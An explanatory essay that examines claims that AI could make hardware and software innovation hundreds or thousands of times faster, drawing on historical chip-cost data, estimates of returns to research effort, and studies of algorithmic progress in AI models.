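# How much AI could speed up hardware and software innovation

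## What a thousandfold speedup would mean, and who has claimed one

Engineers design better chips, programmers and mathematicians find better algorithms to run on them, and researchers use the improved computers in the next round of research. AI systems have begun to do part of this work. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) mentions AI that designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices (the basic operation of neural networks), AI that helps write the code of new AI systems, and AI that runs experiments to improve other AI. Companies now talk about having AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors.

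Nobody knows how much AI would speed up progress in computing technology. Some forecasters expect it to advance two to ten times faster than it does now, and others expect hundreds or thousands of times faster. They disagree partly about facts and partly because of loose wording, since people apply "a thousand times" to quantities that have little to do with one another.

### Hardware, software and research effort

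Hardware innovation improves chips and computers so that they do more computation per dollar or per unit of energy. Software innovation gets more out of the same chips through better algorithms and training data. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a companion to the scenario AI 2027, divide AI progress in nearly the same way, but their hardware side covers all the computing power a project uses, so buying more chips also counts. They concentrate on software because its feedback is quicker. A company can use a better algorithm almost at once, while a better chip design takes a long time to manufacture in quantity.

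The usual measure of software progress is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new method trains an equally good model with a third of the computation, efficiency has tripled.

Both kinds of innovation depend on research effort, which consists of human researchers, AI systems that do research, and computing power for trying ideas out. The research organisation Forethought, in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be*, groups these into two inputs, cognitive labour and compute for experiments. The distinction matters because AI could multiply the labour very quickly while the stock of chips stays about the same.

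Progress grows less than proportionally with research effort, which economists call diminishing returns. Forethought's *Will AI R and D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* gives the familiar reason that researchers make the easiest discoveries first. Ord, following the growth economist Charles Jones, adds that doubling the number of researchers working at the same time less than doubles their output, because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate.

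The symbol r stands for the returns to research effort, defined as the growth rate of a technology divided by the growth rate of the effort behind it. If research effort on algorithms grows by 20 percent a year and algorithmic efficiency grows by 30 percent, r is 1.5. If r is exactly 1, the technology doubles each time effort doubles. The value of r becomes important at full automation, when AI systems do every research task that people do, at no greater cost. From then on, better AI software is itself additional research effort. If r is above 1, each improvement adds enough effort to make the next one arrive sooner, at least in the basic model, while if r is below 1, each improvement takes longer than the last.

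### A better product, faster progress, or more labour

In March 2026, thirty researchers from universities and chip and AI companies set a goal of making AI training and inference (running a finished model) 1,000 times more efficient within ten years. *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this by stacking memory and computing circuits on top of each other, making models leaner, and designing hardware and models together. The goal is a level of efficiency, not a rate of innovation. Reaching it requires efficiency to double about once a year, since ten doublings make 1,024. If efficiency already doubles every year, the goal would be met on time without any speedup in innovation.

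In AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that AI would make software progress 5, 25, 250 and finally 2,000 times faster as it passes four stages of ability. They define a progress multiplier of 5 to mean that one week of research with AI achieves what would have taken five weeks without it.

A huge increase in research labour can produce a much smaller increase in the speed of progress. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* (2025) reports five AI researchers' guesses about a scenario in which 30 digital copies replace each employee and every copy thinks 30 times faster, giving 900 times as much labour. They guessed that progress would be only about 2 to 20 times faster, mainly because experiments would still have to wait for computing power.

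Converting between a rate of progress and the level it produces only requires knowing how long the rate lasted. Converting an input, such as labour or thinking speed, into a rate is harder because it requires a theory of how research works, and most of the real dispute is about that step. A figure for progress deserves suspicion if it was first given as a figure for labour or thinking speed.

### What the factors mean in time

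Multipliers are easier to judge as waiting times. These follow from dividing a year, or a century, by the factor.

| Progress multiplier | A year's progress takes | A century's progress takes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 months | 33 years |
| 10 | about 5 weeks | 10 years |
| 100 | under 4 days | 1 year |
| 1,000 | under 9 hours | about 5 weeks |
| 1,000,000 | about 32 seconds | under an hour |

Even the top row would be a large change. *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, used a threefold acceleration of AI progress as the event to forecast. At that pace, AI would improve every year by as much as it did from before ChatGPT to GPT-5, which took about three years. METR regards that as unprecedented.

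At a thousandfold speedup, the main question is how long it lasts. The following calculation is simple compounding and does not come from a published source. If algorithmic efficiency ordinarily triples each year, one day at a thousand times that pace would contain 2.7 years of progress and raise efficiency about 20-fold. A week would raise it more than a billionfold. A full year would contain a thousand triplings, or a factor of about 10 to the power 477.

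That last number is impossible. Training a large recent model takes very roughly 10^26 arithmetic operations, and after about 20 days at this speed, it would take only one. Progress would hit a limit well before then. So if "a thousand times faster" means a thousand times today's pace of efficiency gains, that pace could last only days or weeks.

It also follows that the speed matters less than the room left for improvement. If algorithms could become a million times more efficient before reaching a limit, a thousandfold speedup would get them there in four or five days, and a tenfold speedup in about fifteen months. The difference is big for anyone who has to react to the change, but the algorithms end up equally efficient either way.

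This arithmetic compares accelerated progress with today's pace, whereas the progress multiplier compares it with what would happen without AI at the same stage. By then, human researchers without AI might be making very slow progress because the easy ideas would be long gone. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the second comparison. Their median guess is that people working without AI and with a fixed stock of chips would need 95 years for the last step of the forecast, so a multiplier in the hundreds or thousands would compress that work into months and implies nothing like 10 to the power 477. A very high multiplier can therefore last longer than the compounding suggests, provided that progress without AI has slowed to almost nothing. The multiplier is then also less impressive, because it partly measures how slow the alternative has become.

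### Who has claimed what

The idea goes back to the British mathematician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". The passage gives no figure for the speedup and doesn't consider diminishing returns. Even for a machine that can design a better one, each further improvement might be harder than the last, and the explosion could then fizzle.

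Solomonoff (1985) supplied numbers twenty years later, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. The cost of computing was halving about every four years, which makes it a thousand times lower in about 40 years. The thousandfold is again a level, reached at ordinary speed. He then assumed that the pace of improvement is proportional to the number of computer scientists, human or artificial, so when there are as many artificial ones as human ones, costs halve every two years. Cheaper computing buys more artificial scientists, who make computing cheaper still, and in his equations the community becomes infinitely large at a definite date. Solomonoff put the hardware equivalent of one human brain at ten million dollars in 1985 and the research community at ten thousand people. After forty years of falling costs, machines equal to that whole community would cost 100 million dollars. If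 ten million dollars a year were spent on such machines from then on, the equations would reach infinity about 11 years later.

He did not believe the infinite result. He wrote that such results usually indicate that the equations have stopped being valid, and his depended on new technologies continuing to arrive after the integrated circuit. He thought a research community at least 100 times as large was very likely. To illustrate this, he listed inventions of the previous hundred years, among them relativity, airplanes, lasers and digital computers, and asked the reader to imagine them all arriving in a single year.

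In that picture, 100 times as many researchers make 100 times as much progress, with no allowance for duplicated work, for ideas getting harder to find, or for the time it takes to build an airplane. Solomonoff suspected that it instead underestimated progress, since the parts of one large machine can share thoughts far better than separate people can. His own equations do not support a steady year at that speed either. They put the community at 100 times its starting size only about six weeks before the infinite point, and at 1,000 times about four days before it, so the thousandfold phase is very short here too.

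K. Eric Drexler went much higher a year later in *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book that popularised molecular nanotechnology. He argued that an artificial brain built from molecular-scale parts could think about a million times faster than a human one, and he expected automated engineering to advance very quickly as a result. His figure is for thinking speed, which is an input to innovation. More recently, *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, refers to superintelligent machines that, on existing hardware, would think at least 10,000 times faster than people. According to the page, these machines would have to spend some time on physical experiments, but this would probably not hinder them much. If experiments did slow them substantially, the speedup in innovation could be modest even if the 10,000 figure is right.

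The most quoted figure comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate, an average speedup of 200 times. He based this on an estimate that the rate of technical progress doubles every decade, which would raise it to about 1,000 times its starting value after a hundred years. Doubling every decade would produce only about 15,000 years of progress, but Kurzweil also thought the doublings would come faster over time.

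Kurzweil predicted a thousandfold rate of progress relative to 2001 as the endpoint of a long historical trend, and he didn't compare a world with AI to one without it. The trend is the weak part of his argument, because "progress" in general has no agreed unit and the acceleration was much smaller where he could measure it. In his data on calculators and computers, speed per dollar doubled every three years before 1950 and every year by 2001, so the pace rose threefold in about half a century. If the pace had doubled every decade, it would have risen 32-fold.

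Later in the essay, Kurzweil writes that with a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and working a thousand times faster, a year would be like a millennium. At a million times the intelligence and speed, an hour would bring a century of progress. A million hours is 114 years, so Kurzweil is converting thinking speed into progress one for one, as if experiments took no time.

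Recent claims from people close to the AI industry are much smaller. In an October 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10, a speedup of about ten times. The passage, quoted in *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024), is about biology and medicine, where research has to wait for cells, animals and patients, so the figure does not carry over to software. Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei was open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of a hundred years in one. Both are speedups of 100 times or somewhat more, so his doubt seems to be about how suddenly such a pace could begin.

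Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), likewise argued that AI could bring a century of progress in less than a decade, but their claim covers technology as a whole. For a claim that broad, "a century of progress" has to mean roughly what people would have achieved by themselves in a hundred years, including any slowdowns. If it meant a hundred annual triplings of algorithmic efficiency, the gain would be more than a factor of 10⁴⁷, which even a tenfold speedup could not deliver.

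## How fast computer hardware has improved, and the research it took

Since the Second World War, the amount of computation a dollar buys has grown by roughly 40 to 90 percent a year. At those rates, a thousandfold improvement takes one to two decades. The chip industry kept up this pace only by expanding its research many times over. The relation between research growth and hardware improvement is the main historical evidence on what a much larger research effort could do.

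### The cost of computation since 1850

The economist William Nordhaus compiled the longest series in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007). It covers the prices and performance of 253 devices, from mechanical calculators to the personal computers of 2006. It measures computing power in multiples of what a person can do by hand, assuming that person takes seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them.

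No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern computer, so Nordhaus chained several together. Up to about 1944, he compared machines by how fast they add. For early electronic computers, he used formulas that also account for memory and the length of the numbers a machine handles. For recent computers, he used benchmark programs that compress files, play chess or simulate physics. Large errors could build up in such a chain over a trillionfold improvement, so a colleague checked it by running a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a Dell computer. In this test, the Dell was about 470 billion times as powerful as a person, compared with 410 billion in the chained index, which is very close for a comparison of this kind.

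The cost of a computation, after inflation, fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006. Almost all of that fall came after 1944. Before then, the gains were around 3 percent a year, about the same as in the rest of the economy, though Nordhaus warns of large errors in the early data. From 1945 to 1980, an inflation-adjusted dollar bought 45 percent more computation each year, and after 1980 it bought 90 percent more each year.

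The pace of improvement in a hardware technology has risen more than tenfold at least once, when relays and vacuum tubes replaced mechanical parts. This suggests that a new kind of technology can raise the pace of improvement well above its earlier trend. But Nordhaus has no figures for the research effort behind the change, so we can infer little from it about what extra researchers would achieve. Since then the pace has stayed in a fairly narrow range. In his estimates, the slowest decade was 1975 to 1985, with a logarithmic rate of 22 percent a year, and the fastest was the decade after it, with 74 percent.

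Estimates of how fast hardware has improved depend almost as much on the measure as on the decade. The US government's price index for computers fell by only 23 percent a year between 1969 and 2004, while Nordhaus's measure fell by about 51 percent a year over nearly the same period. The official index values a computer by its components, while Nordhaus measures how fast it does a set of tasks. Much of the price of a modern computer also pays for drives, ports and other things that do not make it compute faster.

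### Transistors and AI chips

Moore's law began with a 1965 observation by Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, that the number of transistors per square inch had doubled every year since the integrated circuit was invented. Ten years later he thought the growth had slowed somewhat. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) uses the version of the law most common today, in which the number of transistors on a processor doubles about every two years. At that rate, a thousandfold gain takes 20 years. Nordhaus estimates that computing power, which is a different measure from transistor density, grew 18 percent a year faster than Moore's law between 1982 and 2001.

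His series stops in 2006. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, studied later years and accounted for new types of chip and cloud computing. They found that the cost of computation kept falling rapidly, but more slowly since the mid-2010s.

Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 49 percent a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI bases this estimate on the number of chips of each type that customers buy each quarter. Growth has been similar over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the company's P100 did in 2016, adjusted for inflation, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. It therefore offers about 37 times the performance per dollar, which is close to 50 percent growth a year over the roughly nine years between the two chips.

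The table puts the series on one scale. The last column follows from the growth rates by compounding.

| Measure and source | Period | Growth per year | Years for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar (Nordhaus) | 1850 to early 1940s | about 3% | about 230 |
| Computation per dollar (Nordhaus) | 1945–1980 | 45% | 19 |
| Computation per dollar (Nordhaus) | 1980–2006 | 90% | 11 |
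| Transistors per chip (Bloom and colleagues) | 1971–2014 | 41% | 20 |
| AI chip performance per dollar (Epoch AI) | since 2023 | 49% | 17 |

Prices are an imperfect measure of engineering progress. Epoch AI points out that most spending goes to Nvidia, whose profit margins are relatively high, and that some rival chips offer more performance per dollar. If Nvidia cut its margins, the series would jump without any innovation. Purchase prices also leave out the cost of electricity. The related series in Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) has the same limitation, because it uses the cost of buying a graphics processor, the type of chip that trains most AI models. If a new chip had the same price and speed as an older one but used half the power, this measure would show no improvement.

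The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows much faster, doubling every nine months according to Epoch AI, or growing about 2.5 times a year. Better performance per dollar accounts for a factor of 1.5, and customers spending more accounts for the other factor of about 1.7. At this rate, the computing power sold each quarter would grow a thousandfold in about seven and a half years. Most of that growth would come from higher spending and more factories, and the rest from innovation.

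### The research effort behind Moore's law

Bloom and colleagues estimated how much research it took to keep the transistor count doubling. According to their 2017 working paper, they added up the research budgets of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, then divided each year's total by the average income of American men with a university degree. This gives the number of skilled people the money could have hired. The measure counts spending on laboratory equipment as if it had hired people, and it gives more weight to highly paid researchers.

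This effective number of researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about 7 percent a year. The paper treats the growth of transistor counts over the same period as a steady 35 percent a year, again a logarithmic rate. Since 18 times the effort produced the same percentage growth, growth per researcher fell to one-eighteenth of its 1971 level, halving roughly every ten years.

The 18-fold figure depends on which research spending is counted toward Moore's law. Three-quarters of Intel's patents were for semiconductors in 1970, but only 8 percent were by 2010. If each company's research budget is counted only in proportion to the semiconductor share of its patents, research effort rose 8-fold. A broader definition gives 26-fold. The narrow method gives 347-fold for Intel alone, but Intel accounted for 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending in 1971, so that increase mostly reflects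 Intel's own growth.

In a *Must-Read* comment on the study, the Washington think tank Equitable Growth also objects to the unit used to measure progress. It points out that chips had become some 32 million times denser since 1970, so it is not surprising that going from 32 million to 64 million times the original density takes more people than going from one to two. Measured by transistors added, each researcher now achieves vastly more than in 1970. The objection is fair, and the study's authors partly concede it when they write that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" However, it does not affect r, which does not depend on how researchers' productivity is measured.

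### Returns to research effort for chips

Chip density grew by 35 percent a year and research effort by 7 percent, so density doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort (r = 5).

In 43 years, density doubled about 21 times and research effort rose 18-fold, so completing each doubling in the usual two years took about 14 percent more researchers than the one before. Because the increase per doubling was this small, the field could have high returns even though its researchers became 18 times less productive. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling would have taken longer than the last.

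If chips did all the research, doubling their density would also double the research effort. The next doubling would need only 14 percent more effort to stay on schedule, so it would take about 14 months instead of 24. Falling research productivity prevents a constant workforce from sustaining exponential growth, but under full automation, progress would slow only if each doubling needed more than twice the effort of the last, which corresponds to an r below 1.

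By this measure, Bloom and colleagues found weaker diminishing returns in semiconductors than in almost anything else they studied, so the r of 5 for chips is a poor guide to other fields. The same calculation gives an r of about 0.3 for the US economy as a whole and between 0.14 and 0.22 for corn yields.

The estimate of r is uncertain because it depends on how effort and progress are measured. It is about 7 with the narrow measure of effort and about 4.6 with the broad one. If progress is measured by computation per dollar instead of transistor counts, the baseline measure of effort gives roughly 7.5 with Nordhaus's prices and 3.4 with the government's. All of these estimates are well above 1.

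A more serious problem is that the budgets miss some of the research effort. Chip designers benefited from advances in materials science that others paid for, and from computers that became far more powerful for the same money. Bloom and colleagues note that such help would make researchers look more productive, so it cannot explain the decline they found. But leaving it out makes the estimate of r too high. If the true effort, including this help, grew by 14 percent a year instead of 7, r would be 2.5. Nobody has a good measure of the help, but 5 is probably better read as an upper estimate than as a neutral one.

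### Computers have long helped to design computers

One objection to expecting runaway growth from AI, even with an r of 5, is that a similar feedback loop has only modestly sped up progress in hardware. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades. By Nordhaus's figures, computation became more than eight billion times cheaper relative to wages between the 1950s and the early 2000s. Yet its cost fell at about 61 percent a year in the last period he studied, compared with 45 percent in the first decade after the Second World War.

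In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues accept that better chips have long powered better design tools, but argue that AI might differ in how much of the work it does. A program that checks a circuit layout speeds up one step and leaves the rest to people. If software does half of a project instantly, the project goes twice as fast, and making the software even faster doesn't help further. As AI takes over more steps, each improvement in it would speed up a larger share of the research.

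The 18-fold rise in research effort gives this reply some support, since an industry whose computers did most of the research would hardly have needed so many more people (or so much more money to hire them). Full automation has never happened, so the record does not refute the idea that it would lead to runaway growth.

For half a century, chipmakers automated task after task, but the remaining human work continued to set the pace. This history does not support the idea that AI will speed up hardware innovation, and it should discourage anyone who expects AI to do 90 percent of chip research and people the rest. The disagreement is about whether AI will also leave human work that limits the pace, and that can't be settled with historical price data.

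The historical record doesn't show how much design software helped, because there is no comparison case in which engineers worked without computers. No team could lay out billions of transistors by hand, so today's design software may well make engineers enormously more productive. Yet hardware improved at a roughly steady yearly rate, because the problems became harder as the tools got better.

### A gradual rise in effort and a sudden one

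These estimates are based entirely on an industry whose research effort grew by about 7 percent a year. Claims about a thousandfold speedup usually involve research effort growing a hundredfold or more within a few years, which has never happened for chips.

Beyond the usual problems with extrapolation, researchers cannot use a steady trend to separate two effects: how much harder each improvement is than the last, and how much of a larger workforce's effort is lost to duplication at a given moment. Economists describe the second effect with an exponent, λ (lambda), where the speed of progress is proportional to research effort raised to the power λ. Bloom and colleagues assume for simplicity that λ is 1, test their main results with a value of three-quarters, and say that there is no consensus on the right value.

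The data on chips fit an r of 5 with any of these values, provided that the other effect is adjusted to match. The consequences of a sudden thousandfold increase in effort are nevertheless very different:

| λ | Immediate speedup from 1,000 times the effort |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 times |
| 3/4 | about 180 times |
| 1/2 | about 30 times |

Bloom and colleagues add that λ may be lower in the short run than in the long run. Trying to double research within a year would lead to duplicated work and a shortage of talent, while an industry that grows gradually has time to adjust. AI might ease the shortage, since a company can copy a good AI researcher, but copies that think alike could duplicate even more work. The historical value of r doesn't rule out either effect.

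A thousandfold increase in research effort is also far outside the range where the same equation applies. If r is 5 and effort stays at the new level, the equation implies that progress would not slow to its original rate until chips were 10^15 times denser. Each transistor on a flat chip would then be far smaller than an atom. Physical limits would end the speedup long before diminishing returns did, and the time needed to build factories could delay its start.

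## How fast algorithms and AI software have improved

AI software has probably improved faster than chips. Performance per dollar of AI chips grows about 50 percent a year, while by most estimates the computation needed to train an equally good AI model falls by half or more each year. The software estimates are much less certain. They range from about a 1.6-fold to a 60-fold gain in efficiency per year, and part of the measured gain may come from training larger models rather than from new ideas.

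### Holding performance fixed

Estimating gains in algorithmic efficiency requires a fixed level of performance as a target. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient target because many people have since trained copies of it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. The reported gain averages about 2.5-fold per year, and at that rate a thousandfold gain takes about seven and a half years.

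The 700-fold figure appears in a footnote without a derivation, and other records of the same feat suggest that software contributed less. According to AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's figures, reproduced in Willison (2026), OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2, and by January 2026 a better model cost about $73. Part of this 600-fold fall in cost came from cheaper hardware. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), estimates that computation became about 11 times cheaper between 2019 and 2024. Dividing 600 by 11 leaves a roughly 55-fold improvement from better software and data, or about 1.8 times a year.

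Contestants in a public competition to train a small version of GPT-2 all use the same eight Nvidia chips, so differences in hardware don't affect their times. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record time fell from 45 minutes in early 2024 to 2 minutes 20 seconds in autumn 2025, a 19-fold reduction. By 2026 the gain was about 30-fold. Gundlach treats the starting point as typical of 2019 methods and spreads the gain over seven years, which gives 1.6 times a year. Counting only the years of the competition would give a rate several times higher.

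The contestants also have to use the same training text. Gundlach estimates that better text, and better use of it, would raise the total to about 300-fold, or 2.2 times a year. He is unsure of this number because OpenAI published little about how it trained the original.

### Algorithms outside AI

Computer scientists have been improving other kinds of software for much longer, but progress has been very uneven. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), Sherry and Thompson traced 113 families of algorithms, each containing all the known methods for one problem, such as sorting a list. About half improved little or not at all after the first method appeared, while about one in seven improved enormously.

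They counted a new algorithm as an improvement if its number of steps grew more slowly with the size of the problem. For example, a simple way to sort n items takes about n² steps, and a good one takes about n log n. The better method is roughly 15 times faster for a hundred items and roughly 50,000 times faster for a million. So how much a new algorithm improves on an old one often depends on the size of the problem.

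Sherry and Thompson found that 34 percent of the algorithm families already known in the 1970s improved during that decade. The share fell in later decades. Some algorithms had reached their theoretical optimum, so even more researchers could not have improved them. For others, people may have found the easy improvements first.

Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) covers practical performance in areas including chess, factoring large numbers and simulating physics. She found that better algorithms had typically contributed 50 to roughly 100 percent as much as better hardware. Programs for one type of logic puzzle improved by only 5 to 15 percent a year, while some optimisation programs doubled in speed every year.

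The most famous success comes from linear programming, a method for planning under constraints. In an example from the mathematician Martin Grötschel, a production plan that would have taken 82 years to compute in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000. Better algorithms accounted for a factor of about 43,000, which is roughly a doubling every year for 15 years. This is a single planning problem that people remember because the gain was so large, so it is weak evidence of how much the typical algorithm has improved.

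### Estimates for AI models

The first well-known estimate of algorithmic progress in AI was for image recognition. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) re-implemented 15 models and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, a model from 2012. By 2019 the computation required had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months.

For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted an equation to hundreds of published results. They started from an earlier finding about how loss depends on a model's number of parameters N (the adjustable numbers inside it) and the amount of training text D:

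loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that remains however large the model and its data become, and the other constants describe how much size and data help. Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" values that grow exponentially with the calendar year, so a newer model is treated as an older one with more parameters and more text. The fitted growth rates show how much more. They found that the computation needed to reach a given loss halves about every eight months, which means efficiency roughly triples each year.

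In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues combined many benchmarks into one capability score, because loss is a poor guide to what recent models can do. They then estimated how much extra training computation would raise the score as much as a year of software progress. With Meta's LLaMA models as the reference, capability rose by 0.30 a year at a fixed amount of computation, while multiplying the computation by e (about 2.7) raised it by 0.18. A year of software progress therefore had the same effect as multiplying the computation by e^(0.30/0.18), or about 5. With LLaMA 2 as the reference, the factor is 4. Their central estimate is 6, and the intervals for different model families run from 1 to 50.

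The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. For each level of capability, the paper takes the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less training computation than any earlier model, and fits a line through them to estimate how fast the computation needed falls. The median across capability levels is a 16-fold reduction per year, and an average with subjective weights is about 60-fold.

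| What improved | Gain per year | Years to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition (Hernandez and Brown) | 1.7 times | 13 |
| Language-model loss (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues) | 3 times | 6.3 |
| Combined benchmark score (Ho, Denain and colleagues) | 6 times | 3.9 |
| Catching up, median (MIRI) | 16 times | 2.5 |
| Catching up, weighted average (MIRI) | 60 times | 1.7 |

### Why the estimates differ

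Catching up is easier than leading because a company can train a small model on the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the training computation. The 3 percent excludes the computation used to train the teacher, and whoever builds the most capable model in the world has no better teacher to copy. MIRI's 60 therefore describes how quickly others can reproduce a capability, and the number for how fast AI could push its own frontier is probably lower.

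The trend lines are also based on very few models. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training computation. A fivefold saving every month would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, in a year. Ho gives this as an example of how absurd the results can get. The MIRI analysis ends with a guess of a 20-fold saving for the coming year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

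Equations fitted to many models avoid this problem but need stronger assumptions. The 2024 estimate assumes that all developers are equally good at any given date. But the developers with the most computing power may also have the best methods, and the fit can then attribute the effect of one to the other. Parker Whitfill, an economist at METR, calculated that correcting for this could make the estimated rate of progress as much as nine times slower. With updated data, the 95 percent interval around the estimate of 3 runs from 1.5 to 64.

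How much of the progress seems to come from better algorithms also depends on the performance target. Early image models could reach an easy target with more computing power, so better algorithms seem to add little. Epoch AI points out that with a hard target, algorithms seem to explain nearly all the progress, because an early model might need an almost unlimited amount of computation to reach it. Benchmarks are also an imperfect measure because developers can tune a model to do well on a test without making it equally good at other tasks.

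Most of these series cover training and leave out the cost of using the finished model. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gained about as much on some benchmarks as they would have from ten times the initial training, but each answer costs much more. Developers also often train small models for far longer than is efficient so that they will be cheap to run, which shows up as a step backwards in measures of training efficiency.

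Ho's best guess, including the later stages of training, is a 10-fold improvement a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. He admits that his answer might change from day to day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a 2- to 6-fold improvement a year, based on one 2024 study. The low end of both ranges, a 2-fold improvement a year, is only modestly faster than the improvement in chips.

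### A few innovations and a lot of computing power

All of these estimates assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computation in a small training run as in a huge one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They wanted to know which inventions accounted for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

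The researchers began with a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and undid modern improvements one at a time. After each change, they measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. The separate gains, including the one from replacing older designs with the Transformer, multiply to a 21.7-fold reduction, but combining the improvements gave only a 7.9-fold reduction, apparently because some of them fix the same weakness. Including published estimates for changes they hadn't tested, such as better data, raised the total to about 76-fold, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

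Next they compared Transformers with LSTMs, the standard design for text before 2017, by training models of roughly 1.6 to 29 million parameters. The Transformer's advantage grows with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

A new design's advantage can grow with the size of the training run even if nobody changes the algorithm. Suppose the loss above its minimum falls in proportion to C^−a for the old design and C^−b for the new one, where C is the training computation. To reach the same loss, the old design then needs more computation than the new one by a factor proportional to C^(b/a − 1). If b is 20 percent larger than a, a training run 100,000 times bigger makes this factor 10 times bigger. If b equals a, the factor is the same at every size, which is the assumption behind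 the older estimates. When the researchers undid the main improvements made to the Transformer since 2017, b hardly changed.

They found one other gain that grows with scale. In 2020, OpenAI researchers advised developers to use most of any extra computing power to train larger models. Two years later, DeepMind's Chinchilla team showed that the amount of training text should grow just as fast as the model. The two approaches work about equally well for small models, but DeepMind's works better for large ones.

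Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to training runs of about 10^22 operations, the trend level for notable AI models in 2023, though that year's leading models used far more. By their estimate, switching from LSTMs to Transformers cut the computation needed by a factor of 352, the Chinchilla recipe by 3.7, and everything else by 2.6. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. Because the factors multiply, their shares of the gain are best compared using logarithms, and the first two changes, which depend on scale, account for 88 percent. For a small training run of 10^16 operations, the total gain over the period may be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law delivers in ten years.

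Because algorithmic gains depend on scale, the measured yearly rate of improvement also depends on which model is used as the baseline. If a developer trains the same modern design every year and only increases the computing power, its algorithms appear to improve by 63 percent a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer. Both calculations are correct, but only the comparison with the Transformer shows whether developers have recently found better algorithms.

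The extrapolation is the weak point, because the experiments used tiny models and the authors projected the result across about five orders of magnitude. They concede that careful tuning might have made the large LSTMs look better. Their work also stops in 2023, before reasoning models. Ho notes that capabilities kept rising in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training computation, which scale-dependent algorithms cannot easily explain. The exact factor of 352 is therefore not very reliable. The finding that the Transformer's lead widened within the range they tested is more solid, and it is enough to undermine the assumption that savings are equal at every size.

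### Better data

Some of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better training text. Developers used to train on raw web pages and now filter them heavily or have other models write new text. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data accounts for most of the progress, though he sees signs that algorithms have recently begun to contribute more.

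Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the claim directly. They trained models on combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from several years between 2019 and 2025. At 10^19 operations, the newest text gave a gain of 12.0 times and the newest recipe 3.7 times, judged by scores on ten fairly easy tests. Changing both gave a gain of 1.57 times a year. At that rate, a thousandfold gain would take about 15 years.

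These models were also small, and small models probably benefit most from careful filtering because they have little capacity to waste on bad text. Gundlach interprets the GPT-2 records differently. OpenAI trained its model on the same text many times, so much of the later saving came from using more text and training on it only once. He estimates that better text quality alone gave a gain of about 2 to 4 times.

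Which of them is closer to the truth matters for how much AI could speed up progress. AI systems could test thousands of filters on small models, and Patel and Han report that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt said such improvements look easy for automated researchers to find. But most of the collections Patel and Han compared come from the same web archive, and researchers can improve it only so many times by removing parts of it.

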